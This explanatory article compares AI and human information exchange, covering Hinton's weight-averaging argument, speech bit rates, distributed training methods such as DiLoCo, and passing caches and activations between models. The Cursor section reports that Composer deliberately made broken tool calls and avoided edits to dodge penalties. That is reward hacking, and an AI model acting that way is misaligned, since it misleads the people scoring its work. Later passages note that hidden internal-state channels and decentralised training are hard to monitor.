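# Where AI systems exceed people at exchanging information and coordinating

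## What the claim says and how to test it

Because artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on computers, they can copy and send information far faster than people can talk. Two instances of the same system can pool what they have learned, share the numbers they compute internally, or write to each other faster than any person could read. Some researchers conclude that AI already exceeds people at part of *social intelligence*, the ability to understand, inform, influence and coordinate with others, regardless of how it compares with people on other kinds of task. Other researchers doubt that exchanging more information makes a mind more capable, and a few question whether social intelligence is a separate ability.

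### Models, copies and agents

Systems such as ChatGPT run on a *model*, a neural network. This is a large mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and they store whatever the model has learned. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, put the number of weights at about a trillion in PoliticsHome's *AI may soon outsmart humans* (2024), an explainer for legislators. He writes that a model first cuts text into fragments such as "un", "ing" or "may", which the field calls *tokens*. For each token, the model computes a set of numbers that capture what the fragment means in context, such as whether "may" is a month or a verb. The numbers a model computes in this way while it reads and writes make up its *internal state*. Normally nobody sees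 these numbers, and they aren't sent anywhere.

A finished model is a file of weights. Whoever holds the file can run it on many machines at once, and each running *copy* starts with the same knowledge, then gets its own task and text. Human organisations cannot copy a worker this way. A copy becomes an *agent* when software lets it work over many steps and use tools such as a command line or a browser. Agents that can exchange information while they work form a *team*.

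### Hinton's argument

Hinton left Google in May 2023, partly because of his age and partly because he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. At a conference that month, according to Brown's report *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he explained his thinking and said of copies of the same model, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." By contrast, he said, if he had learned a lot of quantum mechanics, getting someone else to understand it would be a long and painful process.

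Hinton's lecture abstract, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, starts from a difference in hardware. Digital computers keep software separate from the machine, so the same weights behave the same way wherever they run. In a brain, knowledge depends on the peculiarities of that particular hardware and dies with it, and a younger learner can acquire it only by imitating an older one, which is slow. Thousands of digital copies of a model can each look at a different dataset and calculate a change to their weights, and then all adopt the average of those changes. Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. In an interview with Alex Kantrowitz, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he added that copies with a trillion weights exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they share changes this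 way.

This is a good argument about training but a weaker one about what happens afterwards. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), notes that current methods end in a model with frozen weights. So when one copy picks something up from a user, the other copies don't learn it unless the first copy writes it down somewhere they can read or the developer trains the model again. Hinton's line about all the others knowing it is true of copies that keep averaging their weights, but most copies in everyday use don't do this.

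### DeepMind's six advantages

Genewein and colleagues give a wider list of six advantages that AI has over biological intelligence, which grow as computers get better. They begin from the fact that an AI system is code and data, which its owners can copy exactly, speed up or pause. They do not sort the six into social and solitary advantages, but doing so is easy enough.

| Advantage | What it amounts to | Is it social? |
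|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | A model can take in several books in seconds | Yes, when another agent or a person is at the other end |
| Internal processing speed | More computing power buys faster thinking, or more of it in parallel | No |
| Working memory and memorisation | Models already memorise large parts of the internet | No, though it helps to remember every message |
| Substrate independence | A system can move to another computer, perhaps while running | No |
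| Lossless replication | Owners can copy a system along with its memories, and stop or restart the copies at will | Indirectly: it supplies the members of a team |
| High-bandwidth sharing of experience | Copies can replay each other's records or pool the raw learning signal | Yes |

The last row repeats Hinton's argument with two limits. Only instances of the same model can pool the raw learning signal, so a group of different models has to share what it learns another way. And a record of what someone else saw and did can lack the causal information a learner needs to make good decisions, so receiving an experience is sometimes less useful than having it.

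*Bandwidth* here means how much information passes between minds or machines per second. Genewein and colleagues think high bandwidth could change how organisations work. Human organisations tend to need deep hierarchies because no one at the top has time to talk to everyone, whereas an AI chief executive might almost literally talk to every employee. Genewein and colleagues are more cautious about whether the group would also become more intelligent. Human groups benefit from dividing up work and from having members who differ. Copies of one model can clearly divide up work, but the researchers consider it an open question how far copies can get a similar benefit from differences, perhaps by starting from different instructions. They also note that the efficiency gains of today's AI collectives often come from working in parallel rather than from specialisation.

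### How fast people exchange information

A *bit* is the amount of information in the result of one fair coin toss. A listener who expects one of two equally likely syllables gets one bit on hearing which it is. With four possible syllables the listener gets two bits, and with eight, three. Christophe Coupé and colleagues measured how many bits per second speech conveys in 17 languages. *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019), from the French research organisation CNRS, describes their method. Ten native speakers of each language read aloud 15 short texts about everyday situations. The researchers counted the syllables per second, estimated how much information a syllable carries given the one before it (5 to 8 bits, depending on the language), and multiplied the two. Spanish speakers say more syllables per second than Vietnamese speakers, but each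 syllable carries less information, and speakers of all the languages convey roughly 39 bits a second. At that rate the trillion bits in Hinton's example would take about 800 years to say aloud.

Other estimates differ, mostly because they count different things. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher whose argument about bandwidth comes up below, has used different figures himself. *Living Together* (Lawrence, 2017) takes 60 bits a second as the maximum for talking or reading and rounds it up to 100 for its calculations. His slides for a public talk (Lawrence, 2026) give 2,000 bits a minute, or about 33 a second.

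Ordinary conversation carries less, about 13 bits a second according to *From "um" to "yeah"* (Bergey and DeDeo, 2024). Bergey and DeDeo had a language model predict each word in a large collection of recorded English conversations from roughly the preceding half-minute of talk, and counted only the information the model failed to predict. The word "protein", for example, is rare in general but easy to predict at the end of a sentence about eating more fish, so it adds little there. More than a tenth of all words carried less than half a bit. Bergey and DeDeo stress that 13 bits a second is an average for unstructured talk and that speech can carry more.

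The lowest figure in circulation is about 10 bits a second, which Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister proposed for human behaviour in general, from typing to memory. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this figure counts only the distinctions that change the outcome of a task, such as which key a typist presses but not how hard she presses it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that the figure is contested and gives 28 to 45 bits a second for reading.

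Lawrence puts the rate for machines at 600 billion bits a minute, which is 300 million times the 2,000 bits a minute for people. With a gap that large, it hardly matters which estimate for people is right.

It matters that the two sides of the ratio measure different things. The human figure counts only the information left after the listener has predicted as much as possible, while the machine figure counts everything the wire can carry, predictable or not. Measuring speech the machine's way gives a much higher rate, because it includes bits that tell the listener nothing new. At CD quality, an ear receives 705,600 bits a second, and telephone systems compress speech to between 4,750 and 23,850 bits a second while keeping it intelligible, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*

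When two agents write to each other in English, each word carries only a few bits, just as it does between people (about four in conversation, by Bergey and DeDeo's estimate). The agents' lead over people then comes from writing more words per second and having more readers at once. That lead can be very large, but it isn't 300 million to one, and a person can still read the messages afterwards if there aren't too many. Agents need the full bandwidth of their connection only when they exchange weights or internal states, which no person can read directly.

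### Capacity, skill and general intelligence

The previous section covers only *capacity advantages*, which are gains from speed, bandwidth, memory or the number of copies. A *skill advantage* is any gain that remains when speed, volume and numbers are equal. Both differ from *general intelligence*, which is the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks.

A system can be far ahead of people on capacity without being ahead on the other two. Tom Griffiths, a psychologist and computer scientist at Princeton, gives an example in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020). Computers have found the shortest way to solve a Rubik's cube from any starting position. It never takes more than 20 moves, and the solutions are stored in a huge lookup table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet. If the table had only as much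 memory as the booklet takes up, it would do worse than any child who had read the booklet. With any amount of memory, the table can only solve Rubik's cubes.

Similarly, a team of agents could send ten thousand messages in the time a human team needs for a meeting, but those messages might still be worse than what the human team would have said.

None of this requires a view on whether AI has reached human level overall. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for one with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks that people care about. An ASI should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so perhaps ten times faster. AlphaGo, which plays the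 board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are each superhuman in only one domain, so neither is an ASI. Genewein and colleagues also expect the first AGI to already be superhuman at many tasks. By these definitions, a system can exceed people at exchanging information and still fall far short of ASI.

A capacity advantage, such as reading faster, is still a real advantage, but it should behave differently in future from an advantage in skill. Capacity grows more or less automatically with spending on hardware, and people can sometimes offset an AI system's greater capacity by adding staff or taking longer. Neither seems to be true of skill.

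### Does a narrow channel make for better minds?

Lawrence thinks the usual comparison has things backwards, and that people are interesting because their channel is so narrow. His measure for this is the *embodiment factor*:

$$\text{embodiment factor} = \frac{\text{computing power}}{\text{communication bandwidth}}$$

A desktop computer in 2017 did about 10 billion arithmetic operations a second and could send about a billion bits a second, a ratio of around 10 operations per bit. For a human brain, Lawrence assumes $10^{18}$ operations and 100 bits a second, a ratio of $10^{16}$. The $10^{18}$ figure estimates what it would take to simulate a brain, and he puts a question mark next to it. The gap between the two ratios would still be enormous if that figure were several orders of magnitude lower.

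Lawrence compares the human condition to a Formula 1 engine on bicycle wheels. People can express only a tiny fraction of what they think, so they have to choose carefully what to say, which requires a good model of the listener. He retells a scene that the playwright Beau Willimon described to him. A man comes home to find his partner, whose mother is seriously ill, sitting in silence. He goes straight to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink, and when she hears the kettle boil she bursts into tears, because she now knows that he knows. They have exchanged hardly any bits of information. *The AI Moment*, a set of lecture notes that restates the theory, goes further and argues that people only need to communicate when they depart from the model that others already have of them. On this account, computers have had no such pressure to model people, so they are impressive at simulating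 the weather and poor at predicting moods.

Griffiths reaches a similar conclusion from three human limits: a short life, one brain's worth of computation, and no way to copy that brain's contents to another. Being eaten by a tiger is a bad outcome for a person, but it need not be for a system that can pass its data to another instance. Because people can't pass on what they know this way, they developed teaching, language and institutions that carry knowledge across generations. A system that can transfer its data directly needs none of these, and Griffiths suggests that such systems might well lack them.

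This seems plausible as an account of where human abilities came from, though it is hard to see how one would test it. It is shakier as a prediction about language models, because a machine can acquire a trait without the constraint under which it evolved. The models learn from text by people who did have to communicate through a narrow channel. Genewein and colleagues make roughly this reply to Lawrence, saying that training on human data seems to give models that can reason with human abstractions, at least to some degree. They leave open whether that is enough. Hinton is much less cautious, and argues in PoliticsHome that a model which predicts the next word really well must have understood what came before.

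So we cannot infer understanding from bandwidth, and agents that share everything have less reason to work out what the others are thinking. AI systems may still understand others, and persuasion experiments are a good place to look for evidence, because an AI system trying to change a person's mind has to use the same narrow channel as everyone else.

### Is intelligence social to begin with?

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) raises a more fundamental objection. Evans and colleagues deny that intelligence is a single quantity that can be above or below "human scale", and they are not sure what human scale would mean, since human intelligence already belongs to groups. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand what they did for the economy, and the system he worked in was, functionally, more intelligent than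 he was. They say the same of language, writing, law and bureaucracy, each of which enabled a new and larger social unit to think. Language models learn from the accumulated record of all this, so Evans and colleagues consider the models' intelligence social from the outset. They also find social intelligence inside single models. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, produces something like a debate between different points of view, and they report that this debate accounts for its better accuracy on hard problems.

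If that is right, it makes little sense to call AI superhuman at social intelligence "whatever its general intelligence", because general intelligence is made up of social intelligence.

Evans and colleagues have a point about the standard of comparison, and Genewein and colleagues partly concede it by measuring ASI against large groups of experts and not against a lone genius. But capacity and skill are still different. Even if intelligence is fundamentally social, one can test whether a group does better when its members talk than when they work apart, and whether any improvement comes from what they say or only from how much they say. Besides, the society Evans and colleagues describe depends on *distinctive* perspectives. Copies of a single model start with the same perspective, so this theory supports Hinton's claim less than it might appear to.

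Lawrence also remarks that an entity that could share all its thoughts would arguably no longer be distinct from those it shares them with. This is awkward for Hinton, because a thousand copies of a model that keep averaging their weights look more like one learner taking in data from a thousand sources than like a society. Hinton's best example of sharing may therefore be the one least related to social intelligence.

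### What to ask of a result

Most of the theoretical dispute will not be settled soon, but particular results are easier to judge. A useful first step is to check which people the AI is compared with, because "better than humans" can mean better than one person, a group of paid volunteers who have never met, or an experienced team of specialists. Hinton compares chatbots with any one person, while DeepMind's ASI has to outperform a small city of experts. A result can easily confirm Hinton's claim without showing that a system meets DeepMind's standard.

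The comparison also depends on time and cost. Agents may finish in a day what takes people a month, but the computing may cost as much as paying those people for a year. Or the people may have had only ten minutes and little reason to try hard. Either comparison can be informative if readers know which one was made.

It is hardest to test whether the gain remains when speed and volume are equal. For a team of agents, the natural control is the same number of agents with the same computing budget but no contact with each other. If they do just as well, the team gained nothing from communicating. For an agent that talks to people, the experimenter can limit it to the length and pace of a human's messages. If the gain remains under such controls, it is evidence of skill; otherwise, it was a capacity advantage. Some kinds of exchange have no fair control. People cannot average their brains at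 any speed, so the gain from averaging weights is a capacity advantage by definition, and experiments can only measure how large it is and where it stops.

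## Averaging what thousands of copies have learned

The averaging that Hinton describes is the standard way to train large models. Researchers call it *data-parallel training*, and one step goes like this:

1. All copies start with the same weights.
2. Each copy reads a different batch of text and tries to predict it, token by token.
3. Each copy computes a *gradient*, a list with one number per weight. The number shows how the copy's error would change if that weight went up slightly.
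4. The machines average the gradients, weight by weight.
5. Every copy shifts its weights a little in the direction that reduces the average error. The copies are now identical again and ready for the next batch.

For $M$ copies the update is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} g_m^{(t)}$$

where $\theta^{(t)}$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $g_m^{(t)}$ is the gradient from copy $m$, and $\eta$ is the *learning rate*, a small number that sets the size of the step. The minus sign is there because the gradient points towards a larger error. Suppose one weight is 0.500 and three copies compute gradients of 0.2, 0.4 and −0.3 for it. The average is 0.1, so with a learning rate of 0.01 all three copies change the weight to 0.499, although the third copy's text alone would have pushed it up. Real training runs adjust the step size for each weight separately,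 but the averaging works the same way.

Averaging the gradients from a thousand equal batches gives exactly the gradient of one batch a thousand times as large. So a thousand copies end up where a single copy would have by reading all the text itself, only much sooner, though each copy's text counts for only a thousandth of the step. Hinton has said that whenever one copy learns something, the others all know it. This is true in the sense that they all have the same weights. But if only one copy reads about an obscure fact, the step may barely change the weights, and then none of the copies, including the one that read about it, will know it. Models have room for very little of what they read. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* puts the amount at 0.075 bits per token of training text for Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights.

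### A trillion bits

Hinton gets a trillion bits by counting one bit for each of a trillion weights. Models of that size exist, such as Composer 2.5, a programming model from the company Cursor, which has 1.04 trillion weights according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. One bit per weight is low, since 16 or 32 is more usual.

How long an exchange takes depends on the connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical home upload speed at 60 million bits a second. At the other extreme, Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated a 1,000 km fibre link and found that one wavelength of light could carry 52 billion 16-bit numbers a second. The table shows how long one update for a trillion weights would take.

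| Channel | At 1 bit per weight | At 16 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Speech (39 bits a second) | 800 years | 13,000 years |
| Home internet upload (60 megabits a second) | 4.6 hours | 3 days |
| Fast network link (400 gigabits a second) | 2.5 seconds | 40 seconds |
| One wavelength of long-distance fibre | 1.2 seconds | 19 seconds |

This is the time for a single step, and training takes many, so the copies need expensive, fast cables to finish in a reasonable time. Epoch AI's example is a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights and needed about 235,000 steps. If the copies exchanged 32 bits per weight over home connections, each step would take eight days and the whole training about 5,000 years.

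### Most of the bits are redundant

The trillion bits can't all be knowledge. In the DeepSeek example, each copy sends an update as large as the model 235,000 times, but the result is one file the size of one model. Everything the model has learned must fit into that file, so nearly all of the traffic adds nothing lasting.

Developers can in fact leave most of it out. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed letting each copy train on its own data for a number of steps, $H$, before it contacts the others. Each copy then reports how far its weights have moved in total, and the machines average these movements:

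$$\Delta = \theta_{\text{start}} - \frac{\theta_1 + \theta_2 + \dots + \theta_M}{M}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{start}}$ is the weights that all $M$ copies began with, and $\theta_1$ to $\theta_M$ are the weights they reach after $H$ steps. Treating $\Delta$ as a gradient and taking a step with momentum, which means continuing partly in the direction of earlier steps, works much better than simply adopting the average of the copies' weights. All copies then start again from the result. With eight copies, Douillard and colleagues matched the performance of ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

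In the original DiLoCo, every copy has to wait for the slowest one. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. They cut the model into 24 fragments and had a central program merge one fragment at a time from whichever copies were ready, giving more weight to copies that had processed more text. The main benefit is that a broken chip no longer stops all the copies. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a version of ordinary training that can continue with fewer chips.

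The new method also saves bandwidth. In simulations of training across eight data centres, it needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for ordinary training, according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026). Real models trained with the method averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% for ordinary training. Google DeepMind also used it to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. That model is still only about a hundredth the size of the one in Hinton's example.

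Others have made each message smaller. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports on a model with 72 billion weights that volunteers trained over the internet, exchanging updates only occasionally and compressing them more than 146-fold. Reddy used simulations to look for the minimum message size. A tiny network needed about 5 bits per weight by the end of its training, while a language model with 70 million weights trained with one bit per weight during the early part of its training. The language model result is from a single run, and the same one-bit code failed on the tiny network, so it is still unknown how many bits per weight a large model needs late in training.

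Even at 0.84 gigabits a second, the copies exchange information about 20 million times as fast as people do by speaking. DiLoCo shows that the trillion-bit figure is a poor measure of how much the copies learn from each other, but Hinton's conclusion would still hold if the rate were much lower.

Reducing the communication needed for training also changes who can train a model and who can monitor the training. In *Agora* (2026), Pluralis Research trained a model with 8.6 billion weights over 40 days on the machines of 330 contributors, mostly consumer graphics cards. Each contributor held only one slice of the model, and nobody ever had all the weights. Epoch AI notes that many proposals for monitoring AI assume that training happens in a few large data centres. At the end of 2025, it found that the largest training runs over the internet used about 1,000 times less computing than the largest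 conventional ones, and thought they were unlikely to catch up this decade.

### When more copies stop helping

A gradient from a small batch of text is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all text. Averaging the gradients from many copies reduces the noise, and using four times as many copies halves it. While the noise is large, doubling the number of copies is almost as good as taking twice as many steps. Once the average is accurate, doubling the number again produces nearly the same step with twice the computation. To make further progress, the copies have to take the step and compute new gradients at the updated weights, which they can't do in advance however many of them there are.

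The point at which this happens is the *critical batch size*, an idea that researchers usually trace to work by McCandlish and colleagues in 2018. Later work measured how it grows. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted in 2024:

$$B^* = 22.91 \cdot D^{0.47}$$

Here $D$ is the number of tokens in the whole training run and $B^*$ is the largest useful batch, also in tokens. For a run of 152 billion tokens, $B^*$ is about 4 million. If each copy reads 4,000 tokens at a time, about a thousand copies can usefully share that batch. With a hundred times as much text, the useful number of copies grows only about ninefold.

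Researchers disagree about what happens beyond the limit. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* treats larger batches as harmful, but *Adaptive Batch Size Schedules for Distributed Training of Language Models* (2024) cites experiments by Shallue and colleagues that found no evidence that they harm the finished model if the settings are tuned carefully. The disagreement may depend partly on what is held fixed, because larger batches leave fewer training steps when the amount of text is fixed.

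Extra copies are harder to justify when developers run out of new text and have to reuse what they have. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that training on repeated text works best with smaller batches than usual. In one example, with a model of 1.5 billion weights and a billion tokens of text, fewer processors with a smaller batch could train a better model than more processors with a larger batch, given the same deadline.

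Epoch AI calculates from the results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that going from one copy to eight with DiLoCo lowers quality as much as losing a third of the computing power. If the trend continued, which Epoch AI calls a naive assumption, 10,000 copies would need six times as much computing power as centralised training to reach the same quality.

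### Why the copies have to stay close together

Averaging only makes sense if a given weight does the same job in every copy. A very small network shows what goes wrong otherwise. It has two units and computes

$$f(x) = a_1\max(0, w_1 x) + a_2\max(0, w_2 x)$$

With $w = (1, -1)$ and $a = (1, -1)$, the output always equals the input, because one unit handles positive numbers and the other handles negative ones. Swapping the two units gives $w = (-1, 1)$ and $a = (-1, 1)$, and the network still does exactly the same thing. But averaging the two sets of weights makes every weight zero, and the resulting network outputs zero for every input.

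Large models have thousands of interchangeable units in each layer. Two models that start from different random weights generally end up with their units in unrelated orders, so simply averaging their weights after training tends to destroy what both have learned. Copies that start from the same weights don't have this problem as long as their weights don't drift too far apart.

This is also why *model merging* can work. A developer trains several versions of one base model, perhaps one on programming and another on medicine, and then combines their weights. The merged model may have some of both skills without further training. But the changes can conflict, and averaging also weakens them. If eight copies move equally far in directions at right angles, the average movement is only about a third as long as each one. Douillard, Rush and colleagues deal with this by averaging the lengths and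 directions separately, which helped when they used more copies. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) examines whether merging methods can improve DiLoCo's average, which is lower in quality because the copies communicate less.

Small discrepancies add up too. In one of Reddy's simulations, transmission errors gave each site a slightly different version of every update. After 40 rounds the model's error was 0.8% higher than with a perfect link, and after 640 rounds it was 28.6% higher. Sending every site an exact copy of the weights every ten rounds brought this down to 0.9%. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) warns that DiLoCo depends on successful exchanges to reset disagreement between copies, and that training can become unstable if developers ignore failed exchanges.

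### Do released copies learn from each other?

Copies of a deployed AI model mostly don't learn from use, because their weights are frozen. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes how user feedback can reach the weights only through the next version, which developers train and test separately. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that when a chatbot seems to remember someone, it is looking up notes in a separate database.

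One reason is *catastrophic forgetting*: training a model on something new tends to overwrite what it already knew. Another is that developers would no longer be running the model they had tested. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning after release is the loss of certification, because benchmark reports, safety reviews and outside approvals refer to one specific set of weights. Transformer quotes the computer scientist Yejin Choi making a similar point, that earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore" if a model keeps learning.

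Cursor probably has the closest thing to Hinton's picture in a commercial product. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with its model Composer and turns the users' reactions into scores. It then adjusts all the weights to favour what scored well, runs its tests and releases the result. The cycle takes about five hours, so what happens to one copy in the morning can change every copy by the afternoon. In a comparison on live users, the gains were modest. The amount of Composer's code that users kept rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

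Bad habits are shared as well. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly, such as with a malformed command. Composer learned to make broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because this avoided a bad score. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues saw in their monitoring that it was making fewer edits, and changed the scoring.

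A Dwarkesh Podcast essay argues that this method works only for lessons that millions of users have in common. Cursor's autocomplete model, for example, learns from more than 400 million requests a day, but they all train it to predict the edits that users will accept. How a particular company's departments fit together comes up in far too few sessions to have much effect on the weights. According to the essay, it is a waste that the leading developers use 30 to 50% of their computing to serve users and learn so little from it.

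Text can still carry lessons from one session to others. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with training the weights, using a model with 9 billion weights. They gave it 109 tasks in four settings, such as fixing bugs in one code repository or faulty queries to one database, and measured whether earlier tasks helped with later ones. The model succeeded 28.8% of the time without any memory and 49.4% when it could reread records of its earlier attempts. Also training the weights on those attempts raised the success rate to only 51.6%.

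Judging by the logs, the model in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment seems to have been mostly learning where things were. With records to reread, it looked fewer things up, but it also often skipped checking its work. Training the weights helped restore the checking. Notes may therefore be a good way to pass on where things are, but less good for passing on how to do something well. If so, the result conflicts less than it first appears to with Dwarkesh Podcast, which compares learning from notes to teaching the saxophone by having each beginner try it once and write advice for the next. By contrast, *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) found that on a task with an adversary, updating the weights carried over better to later situations than keeping the experience as text, and the model forgot less.

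Some researchers hope to avoid the choice with new kinds of network. Google's Nested Learning, for example, has some weights that change quickly and others that change slowly, so that new lessons don't have to overwrite old ones. The largest model mentioned in the magazine Transformer had 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told the magazine that the method was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less."

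### Compared with teaching and writing

Suppose a thousand students each read a different book, and each then gives the others a one-hour lecture on it. Everyone listens for about a thousand hours, or half a year of full-time work, and remembers a fraction of it. A thousand copies of a model can combine what they have learned by averaging their gradients in about a minute, which leaves them all in exactly the same state. Genewein and colleagues expect that such sharing could eventually make the culture of very advanced AI systems develop much faster than human culture.

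But the students get far more out of each bit. A one-hour lecture carries about 140,000 bits, and a good one can convey the main argument of a book because, as Lawrence would expect, the lecturer has had to choose what is worth saying. An exchange of gradients for a trillion weights takes at least several million times as many bits and produces one of several hundred thousand small training steps.

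Teaching and writing also work between people whose brains have nothing like a common set of weights. A physicist can learn from a historian, or from someone who died 300 years ago, and can decide that the historian is wrong. Averaging includes no such judgment, because the basic formula counts every copy's gradient equally, whether its batch came from a good textbook or a page of nonsense. Somebody therefore has to judge the material before training starts or test the model when it ends.

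## Passing internal states and hidden traits between related models

Agents in the middle of a task can't average their weights, but one can pass its internal state directly to another instead of putting everything into words. A model trained on another model's output can also take on that model's preferences, even if the output is only numbers. People can't read what passes in either case, so both are hard to supervise. But it is easy to overestimate how much information passes between models in these ways.

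### The key-value cache

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. In each layer, it computes lists of numbers called *keys* and *values* for every token. A key works roughly like a label, and a value like the content behind it. To predict what comes next, the model compares the latest token with the keys of earlier tokens and blends the values whose keys match best. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them in a *key-value cache* instead of recomputing them for each new token.

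Once the cache exists, the model no longer needs the text it was computed from, and *Agent Primitives* (2026) explains that passing caches between agents depends on this. Agent A sends its cache, and the software joins it to agent B's cache layer by layer and renumbers the positions so that B can treat the two as one continuous text. Agent B can then continue as if it had read everything that A read.

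The cache is enormous compared with the text. Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, has 32 layers. In each layer it stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, and each of these is 128 numbers long:

$$32 \times (8 + 8) \times 128 = 65{,}536 \text{ numbers per token}$$

At 16 bits per number, the cache for one token takes up 1,048,576 bits. The token is one choice from a vocabulary of 128,256, so it can carry at most $\log_2 128{,}256 \approx 17$ bits. The cache is therefore about 62,000 times the size of the text. A document of 10,000 tokens fits in 21 kilobytes, and its cache takes up 1.3 gigabytes. Sending the cache would take three minutes over a typical home connection, but 26 milliseconds over a 400-gigabit link in a data centre.

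### What a copy could work out for itself

Sending the cache to a second copy of Llama 3 8B saves computation but adds no information beyond the 10,000 tokens of text, even though the cache contains 62,000 times as many bits. The copy already has the same weights, so it can compute the same cache from the text.

Sparing an agent the reading often doesn't save much work, either. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) timed Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It took 27 milliseconds to read a 170-token question and 281 milliseconds to write an 11-token answer, or about 160 times as long per token to write as to read. Sparing an agent the writing of a message therefore saves far more time than sparing it the reading. Skipping the reading matters mainly for long documents that many copies need, and software for running models already reuses caches for that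 purpose.

The cache gives the receiver new information only if the receiver could not have computed it on its own. That could be because the receiver never saw the text, the sender is a different model, or the sender did some intermediate reasoning that it didn't write out.

### When the receiver lacks the text

*Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (Ramesh and Li, 2025) tests two copies of the same model, A and B, on two simple games in which only A sees the facts. In one, A reads that Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens, and B has to say which country she is in. In the other, A reads a tip sheet about three companies, and B has to pick one to invest in.

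Ramesh and Li didn't transfer a whole cache. They paused B's computation after layer 26, replaced the numbers for the last token of its prompt with the corresponding numbers from A, and let B continue. These numbers between layers are called *activations*. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| What B receives from A | Countries game | Investment game |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 54% |
| A written message | 77% | 86% |
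| A's activation for one token | 83% | 96% |
| A's whole prompt | 86% | 100% |

A single list of 4,096 numbers gave B nearly everything it needed and worked better than a message written by A. But forwarding A's prompt, which was only a sentence or a short paragraph, would have worked even better. The list may have beaten the message partly because small models write poor messages.

Fu and colleagues found another way for a cache to carry information the receiver hasn't read. They gave a model some worked examples followed by a question, then deleted the examples' part of the cache. The model answered 62.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 58.4% when it had never seen the examples and 63.4% when it kept the full cache. About four-fifths of the benefit therefore remained in the question's part of the cache. A receiver given only that part would benefit from examples that don't appear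 in the question's text.

### When the models differ

Fu and colleagues' Cache-to-Cache method connects two different models, the *sharer* and the *receiver*, that have both read the same question. Their caches have different shapes, and the numbers in them mean different things, so the researchers trained a third network, the *fuser*, to translate the sharer's cache and add the result to the receiver's. A learned gate switches this addition on or off for each layer. The fuser learned from 500,000 general examples while the sharer and receiver stayed frozen. With 478 million weights, the fuser is nearly as large as the receiver in the main experiments, Qwen3-0.6B.

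The table gives average accuracy over four multiple-choice tests, with a slightly smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, as the sharer.

| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver after further training, without a sharer | 41.5% |
| Receiver with a written analysis from the sharer | 42.6% |
| Receiver with a fused cache from a copy of itself | 46.4% |
| Receiver with a fused cache from the sharer | 48.0% |

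Fusing the caches beat text by about 5 percentage points and was faster. On one test the exchange took 0.45 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for text, because the model sharing its cache didn't have to write 80 tokens of analysis first.

However, the cache from a copy of the receiver brought 9.5 of the 11 points, even though a copy given the same question has no new information to add. Most of the improvement must therefore come from training the fuser and from the extra computation, which leaves about 1.5 points for the other model's interpretation of the question. Fu and colleagues read this comparison more favourably, as confirmation that the second model contributes its own understanding. It seems to, but only a little in this pairing. Larger sharers generally brought larger gains, so a sharer with much more knowledge than the receiver may contribute more.

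In another pairing, the sharer was Qwen3-4B-Base, a larger model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Alone, it scored only 1% on a general-knowledge test, but as a sharer it raised the receiver's score from 35.5% to 44.0%. A written analysis from the same model worked just as well (43.9%), but took seven and a half seconds, while the fused cache took less than half a second.

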